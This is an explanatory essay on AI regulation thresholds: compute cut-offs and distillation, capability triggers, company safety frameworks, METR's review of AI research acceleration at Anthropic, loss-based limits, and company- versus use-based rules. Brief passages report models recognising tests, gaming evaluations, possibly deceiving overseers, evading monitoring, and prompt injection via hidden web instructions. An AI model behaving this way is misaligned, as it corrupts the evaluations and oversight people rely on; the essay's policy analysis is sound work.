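The better distillation works, the more the EU's exclusion of the teacher's compute matters. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student would need 3 × 10^24, not counting any private synthetic data, and would fall below both the American and the EU thresholds. DistilBERT was far smaller than today's large general-purpose models, so the ratio may not carry over to them.

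If the teacher was above the threshold, its developer should already have tested it by the time anyone distils it, so a regulator would have some warning of what a student might be able to do. But the student may belong to a different company and lack the teacher's safeguards, and a law based on compute alone would not require tests of a student trained with less compute than the threshold.

Distillation and cheaper training also increase the number of companies a regulator has to watch. Caputo argued that the EU's system implicitly depends on a small group of leading developers whom officials already know. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, but it has to notice the model first, which becomes harder as more companies can produce such models.

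### The case for keeping the proxy

Critics raised most of these problems while lawmakers were still debating the thresholds. In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker called compute thresholds short-sighted. In Ansari's summary, she argued that they ignore improvements made at inference and assume a stable relationship between compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support. She also argued that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. That September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and asked whether a law should be based on cost and computation at all, or on a system's "actual risks".

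Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after the veto, answered the critics by pointing out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Dangers that no existing model poses, such as real help for an amateur trying to build a biological weapon, would therefore probably appear first in the largest training runs. Regulators could use a threshold set just above the current generation to identify which new models to test, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

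Transformer's other main argument was that, without some filter, a law based on dangerous capabilities would require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such risk. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be applied only after release, which may be too late.

As Hooker described, inference now matters a great deal, and the relationship between compute and capability has proved unstable. Her criticism of thresholds as policy has had less success. California, New York and Illinois all adopted a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations after she wrote, and Newsom himself signed the California law. Ansari shares many of her concerns but still considers training compute useful for an initial screening, as long as regulators don't rely on it alone.

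Transformer's claim that the largest runs produce the strongest models needs more qualification than it did in 2024, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute. That may have been a temporary exception, as Epoch AI predicts in the title of its article on GPT-5 that GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little or even do harm at small scales, but become more valuable as training compute grows. A company with the latest methods and the most compute should therefore keep an advantage over one that has only the methods.

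Nesov uses similar reasoning to argue against the most pessimistic reading of Kaplan's disclosure. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, far beyond most companies' budgets. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows that a big efficiency gain doesn't necessarily make the strongest models affordable for everyone.

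Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But much of that compute is spent on experiments, which the EU leaves out of its count. A company could use an enormous amount of compute to discover a better method, then use that method to train a model in a fairly small run. The EU's total would include only a small part of the compute that was essential to the model's capability.

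Compute therefore still separates the leading models from the great majority of AI systems, but it is much less reliable for ranking the leading models. The 10^26 threshold now seems to fall in the middle of that group. It also works better as an early warning than as a lasting boundary. If a new danger appears first in the largest training run, the law can cover that model. If the compute needed to match the model then falls sixfold a year, regulators would have about 15 months before a developer could match it with a tenth of the compute.

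A legislature can respond to the drift by lowering the threshold, but this would cover more models and would have to be done regularly. California's Department of Technology will review its definition of a frontier model once a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by more than 80 per cent between reviews. Heim and Koessler, who support compute thresholds, always expected regulators to update them and to add other measures. Another remedy is to also cover models with capabilities similar to those of a model above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. Transformer called that clause "a bit of a fudge" but thought it worth having.

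## How do capability triggers work, and can the capability be measured in time?

A trigger based on a dangerous ability doesn't go out of date when training takes less computation. A law covering any model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would apply whether the developer used 10^26 operations to train it or a tenth as many. But the tests have to show whether a model has the ability before anyone can use the model to cause harm.

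### Capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation guidance, for instance, sets a risk threshold of at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. People often treat a capability trigger as a limit on risk, and OpenAI's first safety framework called its capability levels "risk thresholds".

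Risk thresholds are more principled, since the public ultimately cares about harm, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, points out that aviation regulators have long records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have neither advantage. They can test what a model does much more easily than they can estimate how many people will misuse it.

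Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. An invented example shows how the two connect. Suppose the public will tolerate at most 0.1 percentage points of added risk per year of a mass-casualty biological attack from one model. Suppose also that 20 people a year attempt such an attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The model can then raise each person's chance to at most 6 in 100,000, because

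20 × (0.00006 − 0.00001) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

That amount of help becomes the capability threshold. If 40 people make the attempt, the limit falls to 3.5 in 100,000, even though the model is the same. A capability threshold therefore always depends on a guess about attackers and defences, even if it is written only in terms of the model.

In practice nobody can measure a success rate of 6 in 100,000 or count the would-be attackers, so companies describe their thresholds in words. Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when attackers can't access the model.

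### One trigger, step by step

A trigger for biological weapons starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. The attacker might be someone with basic technical training who can find published papers but can't do the laboratory work or figure out why it failed.

The developer then defines the capability that would remove those obstacles. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers specify the capability in advance, which makes it harder for them to decide, once a test shows that a model has it, that it isn't so dangerous.

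Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a real weapon, so the tests are proxies. A developer might begin with written questions about laboratory problems. The Forum also describes a more realistic and much more expensive test, in which novices simulate the central steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps.

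Such trials are often inconclusive. Suppose 10 of 50 novices succeed with the model and 5 of 50 succeed without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all.

Developers therefore need a *safety margin*, which means acting on results somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. The margin has to cover errors in the test, better ways of using the model that people discover after its release, and any progress before the next test.

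Next, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and that decision depends a good deal on the burden of proof. The trial above would trigger a rule that applies unless tests rule the danger out, but not one that applies only when tests show that a model is dangerous. Crossing the threshold brings duties, such as stronger protection against theft of the weights, filters that block dangerous requests, or a delay to the release.

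### Company frameworks and the EU's risk tiers

Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with such policies in 2024: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated one, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has been in effect since 8 July 2026.

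The frameworks differ in how they treat AI that speeds up AI research. Companies track this ability because it could make models improve faster than people can test or oversee them. In the table, the Anthropic row follows Zinner's account in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows describe the 2025 versions of those companies' frameworks.

| Framework | Trigger for AI research | What follows |
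|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | A model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; *or* the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation a substantial cause | Plans to record critical development work, monitor staff and AI systems, and assess alignment systematically |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": the model is worth a capable mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": it can do research at a superhuman level, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
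| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI progress speeds up substantially compared with historical rates; *or* the model can fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google at comparable cost | Stronger security; a safety review before release and before large-scale internal use |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Each company sets its own measurable tiers for loss of control and three other risks | The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if it isn't |

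A company whose progress had sped up threefold would be past Anthropic's level but short of OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google DeepMind gives no number.

The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for providers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must base their tiers mainly on capabilities, set at least one tier above what their model has reached, and allow a safety margin, which should cover weak testing among other things. The code doesn't set a common level, so two companies can place equally capable models in different tiers. California also leaves large developers to set their own thresholds.

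### Two decisions without a clear result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons, and with tighter security for its weights. The company took these measures without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, because it could no longer rule that out, as it had for earlier models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for the same reason.

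This was a sensible response to an unclear result. The safeguards had drawbacks for Anthropic and may have blocked some legitimate biology questions, but the company could keep selling the model while it continued testing. If its only option had been to withhold the model, it would have faced much more pressure to interpret the result as reassuring.

Anthropic's decision of November 2026 concerned its own research. Zinner traces the decision through successive versions of the prospectus for the company's planned public share sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met its AI-research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current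 models".

A day earlier, Anthropic had published safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the research is heading rather than about a single model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had just examined the same question. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

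The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines the results of many tests. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's threshold of two is well inside these ranges, so the data couldn't show whether the company had crossed it.

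The threshold also depends on the cause of the speed-up. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A rule that counts only training compute would have missed this change.

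A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows that a sharp threshold can be awkward when an estimate falls close to it. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

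METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either estimate, but the policy treats models differently depending on which side of the threshold they fall.

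Acting on expectations avoids some of this delay. Benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will decide late. But outsiders can't check the expectation. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it made METR leave forecasts out of the published assessment. A law with the same wording would work well only if companies were candid about what they expected.

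It also isn't clear how much the November decision changed. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. Later that month the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI improving itself, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

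### How tests mislead

A test shows what a model does with a particular set of instructions and tools. *Elicitation* means getting the best performance out of the model, for example by writing better prompts or building better software around it. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for the same tests of programming, cybersecurity and AI research. The lower one assumes a basic agent with no extra inference compute, and the higher one assumes that developers have optimised the agent's tools and prompts. A company that tests only the basic agent will underestimate what a determined user can get from the model, especially since that user may have months to experiment.

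Models can also distort test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole may inflate a model's score. A model that recognises a safety test may behave more cautiously than it would with a real user, so the developer could release it without learning what it can do.

Even a valid test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

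METR has had the same problem with much harder tests. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that in March 2026 METR put the horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That estimate could not have shown whether the model met a 24-hour threshold.

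Companies also write and mark most of their own tests. Anthropic argued in a February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and part of its evidence was a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and criticised the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

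The marking error was small, and an outsider caught it. The more worrying criticism is that Anthropic, in its argument, largely overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Even if the marking is accurate, a company that chooses the threat model can leave out the case that would cause it trouble.

Finally, the results may arrive after a company has started using the model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an unnamed internal-only model in the company's August 2026 report. The model was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, about a month of progress, but it scored much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8 per cent on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. A duty that starts at public release would never apply to this model, even though research inside the company is where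 this ability matters.

### Margins, outside evaluators and forecasts

A safety margin is the simplest remedy, but its size has to match the pace of progress. If Anthropic's index rises 1.5 points a month and the company tests every three months, a margin below 4.5 points won't cover the progress made between tests. If the pace doubles, the same margin lasts half as long. But very wide margins bring in many models that turn out to be harmless, which is the complaint people make about compute thresholds.

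Outside evaluators can correct some of the bias in a company's own tests. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's work shows how useful this can be, because its staff could compare the public August report with the private one.

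The arrangement still gives the company a lot of control. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and withholding it may even be good for safety. But readers have to trust METR's judgement. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A legal right of access would remove the worry about losing access, and a regulator could read the redacted evidence in confidence.

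Forecasts address the delay more directly. The EU code asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached. Such estimates can be uncertain. Apollo Research's method, for example, predicts a model's rating in a public chatbot ranking from its release date, then predicts test scores from that rating, so an error in the first prediction carries into the second. A forecast like this is good enough for deciding when to test, but it is a weaker basis for ordering a company to stop work, unless the potential harm is so serious that waiting would be worse.

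### Pretraining loss as an early measure

Some researchers want a measure that is closer to capability than compute is, but available earlier than a full set of danger tests. Pretraining loss is one candidate. For a text of *N* tokens it is

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log(probability the model gave each correct token)

With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41 per cent, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50 per cent. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of a measure called *perplexity*.

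Loss has a clear advantage over a FLOP count because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, its model reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Kaplan also considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity to coordinate safety measures between companies, and published OpenAI's own loss figures with the proposal. He expects important new capabilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests. He therefore proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they have reached a specific milestone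 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

Models could reach the limits quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing Pachocki's window of 0.02 would have taken eleven months at the older rate and would take about seven weeks at the newer one.

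Kaplan welcomed the data but objected to limits based on loss, mainly because loss doesn't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Faisal reports from Kaplan's post that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.902 to 0.904. However, GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index, while o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored higher. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed the more capable o3. Low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss does not reliably show that a model lacks capability.

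Kaplan also argued that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. He also said a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

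The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest, because it applies even if every company is honest. But it only counts against using loss as the sole limit, and Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring loss per character on a shared text, as long as no developer had trained on it.

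### Composite capability indices

An index of the finished model's abilities does register the effects of reinforcement learning. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to put models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that researchers can estimate *C* from any subset of the benchmarks. They can therefore add harder tests when the old ones stop being useful, without starting a new scale.

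Anthropic's version shows why a regulator couldn't simply adopt a company's figure. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to a companion page titled *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Different measures of general ability can also show different rates of progress. METR's time-horizon data showed an acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024, less than half the acceleration Epoch AI found on its index from April that year.

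An average can also hide the ability that matters. The index score of Anthropic's internal model barely changed while its score for replacing researchers jumped, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous despite a modest overall score. An index is therefore better for choosing which models to test closely than for deciding that a model is safe.

Kaplan would track an index alongside loss, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded outside auditors would verify the results. He connects these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. That would leave time to test the model before it helps build its successor. But the wait would have to be long enough for the tests,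 and METR's assessment of one company took eleven weeks.

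## Should scrutiny attach to the company or the use instead of the model?

Capability triggers can also discourage developers from testing. If finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise this problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They would avoid it by regulating the companies at the frontier, whatever their individual models can do.

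### The case for regulating the company

Their sample rule covers any business that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose to count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

Supporters of company-based scrutiny argue that much of the risk comes from how a developer runs its business. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. The developer might vet new staff poorly and hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent theft and sabotage. Rules about the properties of models don't address these risks. They also don't handle combinations of models well. A company might own a very capable agent that knows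 nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

American regulators approve medicines product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. They supervise many banks as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse those systems.

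A company-based rule also doesn't need to define what counts as a new model. California requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, and large developers must explain how they decide which changes are substantial. Under the Carnegie proposal, a company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between.

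A company could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already disregard such structures, for instance with the common-control tests in banking, and that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Unlike a training run, research spending also appears in company accounts, which investors and tax authorities have their own reasons to examine. But a large technology company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as advanced AI research and which as ordinary product work. That freedom could put a company spending $1.1 billion below the threshold, though it hardly matters for one spending $10 billion.

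They concede that the rule would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good way to regulate them. They would still want special rules for the leading developers, because new kinds of risk would probably appear at those companies first.

### The Californian objection

Three weeks earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had been less favourable, calling generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Governor Newsom requested the report after vetoing SB 1047. It divides thresholds into four types, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of development (such as training compute), the model (such as its test results) and the model's impact (such as its number of users).

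The main argument against setting thresholds by company size is that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek has shown. A law that counted employees could treat even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as small. It might also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI, because company-wide figures don't separate AI work from other work.

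This criticism conflicts with the Carnegie proposal less than it seems to, because it is aimed at customary measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works, and spending on AI research is not one of those. A threshold of $1 billion in AI research spending would exclude a supermarket chain with a chatbot project and include a lab with few staff and an enormous computing bill. It would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply.

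Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule, then ask how early anyone can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Revenue does well on all three questions. A company knows last year's sales before it starts training, accountants have standard ways to measure them, and a listed company publishes them. Revenue indicates almost nothing about how dangerous a model is, but it is a reasonable way to decide which companies can afford heavier duties.

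### Compute first, then revenue

The three American state laws use revenue for roughly that purpose. The $500 million test applies only to a company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations, and it counts the previous year's revenue of the company and its affiliates together. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI lab into a subsidiary with no sales. The revenue of an investor with a large stake but no control doesn't count.

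California's $500 million revenue threshold came out of political bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. New York first defined a large developer by compute, then switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

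*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written shortly before the California bill passed, objects that the test counts revenue from all of a company's business. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Very few of them will train a model with 10^26 operations, and the post predicts that nearly all of them will license one instead. Its other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that if the danger comes from a model's capabilities, the model is not safer just because a small company trained it.

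The test also relies on the previous year's revenue, so a start-up with revenue of $200 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would stay in the lighter tier until January 2028. The Carnegie rule reduces this delay by including companies that plan to spend enough in the current year.

### Three invented companies

Suppose a rich firm trains a small, efficient model, a poor lab trains a very large one, and a third company fine-tunes someone else's open model (one whose weights anyone can download). The table shows how three rules would apply to them, assuming they also operate in the EU.

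| Company | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | $1 billion research test (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | EU 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich firm: $20 billion revenue, $3 billion AI research, model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| Poor laboratory: $40 million revenue, $300 million AI research, model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Not covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
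| Fine-tuner: $10 billion revenue, $200 million AI research, adds 10^23 operations to an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 | No duties or the full set, depending on the reading | Not covered | Probably not the model's provider |

The state laws don't cover the rich firm because they apply the revenue test only to companies that have passed the compute test. Even if another of the firm's models passed 10^26 operations, its smaller model would stay largely outside the law. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a large developer's safety framework applies to its "frontier models", and reporting a serious incident that involves any other model is voluntary. California therefore places heavier duties on larger companies, but most of the duties still concern particular models.

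The laboratory sells little, but it must have wealthy backers, because renting chips for its training run would cost about $140 million by Heim and Koessler's figures. It could raise $2 billion from investors and stay in the lighter tier. There it would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to publish a summary of any risk assessment. Even these lighter duties look weak in New York, because the penalty clause in the State Senate's text mentions only large developers.

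The statutes don't make clear whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the original developer's compute. Curl (2025) argues in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the law seems to count it, because a model's total covers every stage of its training. If so, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's open Qwen models for customer service. Alibaba hasn't disclosed Qwen's training compute, so Airbnb might not be able to find out whether the law applied.

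*More on SB 53* takes the opposite view, that a company customising someone else's model has no duties, although a reader disputes this in a comment on the post. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's matching definition as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, but doesn't list fine-tuning among the excluded activities.

The narrower reading seems to fit the definition of a developer better, since Airbnb wouldn't have used anything like 10^26 operations. But as Curl points out, it would let companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fine-tune open models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight. Curl suggests counting the compute from every stage but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would add another company-based test, and someone would have to define "substantial".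 California still has to decide which companies to cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie guide to implementing the law.

### The case for looking at use

Supporters of use-based rules point out that the same model, with the same training compute, can do very different amounts of harm depending on how widely it is used. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of qualified applicants. It would wrongly reject 10 people if one company used it to screen 500 qualified applicants, and 100,000 if employers across a country used it to screen 5 million.

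The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses separately from its rules for general-purpose models. The list includes certain systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, border control and the courts. A small, cheap model can fall under the high-risk rules if an employer uses it to rank job applicants, while a much larger model that only suggests recipes does not.

Reach is another way to measure potential harm. Bommasani and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They also note that the AI Act lets the Commission consider whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. A measure of reach would cover a popular model even if its developer had used little compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this argument. If hundreds of millions of people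 and businesses rely on one system, an attacker could use it to disrupt much of the economy by planting hidden instructions in web pages, even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

But they argue that use-based laws can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people use AI than build it. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job advertisement on social media might have counted, since an algorithm decides who sees it.

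That example shows the danger of a loose definition more than a flaw in use-based rules generally. A law that covered only systems that score or reject applicants would not apply to the advertisement. Their argument about foresight applies more widely, because legislators would struggle to list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model in advance.

User numbers also become available late, and the developer of an open model may never know them. Enforcement is another problem for rules that depend on a company's own view of how it uses AI. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

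### Dangers before release

A use-based rule works well for unfair hiring decisions, because the harm happens when an employer uses the system. It works poorly for some dangers that arise before a model is released. A model might learn during training to deceive the people overseeing it, and its eventual users would have little chance of noticing. If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, they can run it without the developer's safeguards.

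A developer can also cause harm by using its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that secretly uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets. A law that listed automated trading as a risky use could cover that case. But Anthropic was using the unreleased model in its August risk report for AI research, which isn't on the EU's list of risky uses. A threshold based on user numbers wouldn't help either, since the model's only users could be a few hundred researchers.

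The state laws cover part of this gap. In California, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report. Large developers must still explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of California's bill would have made the assessments of internal models public. The final version keeps the summaries confidential.

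Small developers have none of these internal-use duties, so the poor laboratory could run its 2 × 10^26 model privately for years without assessing it. It could also distill that model into a student model below the threshold and release only the student. On a narrow reading of the law, neither model would then need a transparency report. Curl thinks California may have to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total to prevent this.

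Theft receives even less attention. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, but the law doesn't mention the secret training methods that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about. California and New York count unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has been hurt, when a warning would be most useful, therefore doesn't have to report it on that ground.

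## Why did accounting regulators reject a five per cent cut-off?

For years many American companies and auditors dismissed errors in a company's accounts if they were below 5 per cent. In 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, told them that the percentage alone wasn't enough, because an error can be small in dollars and still be something shareholders would badly want to know about. AI reporting has a similar problem. A Californian developer whose model weights are stolen may have nothing to report until someone is hurt.

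### "Would", not "might"

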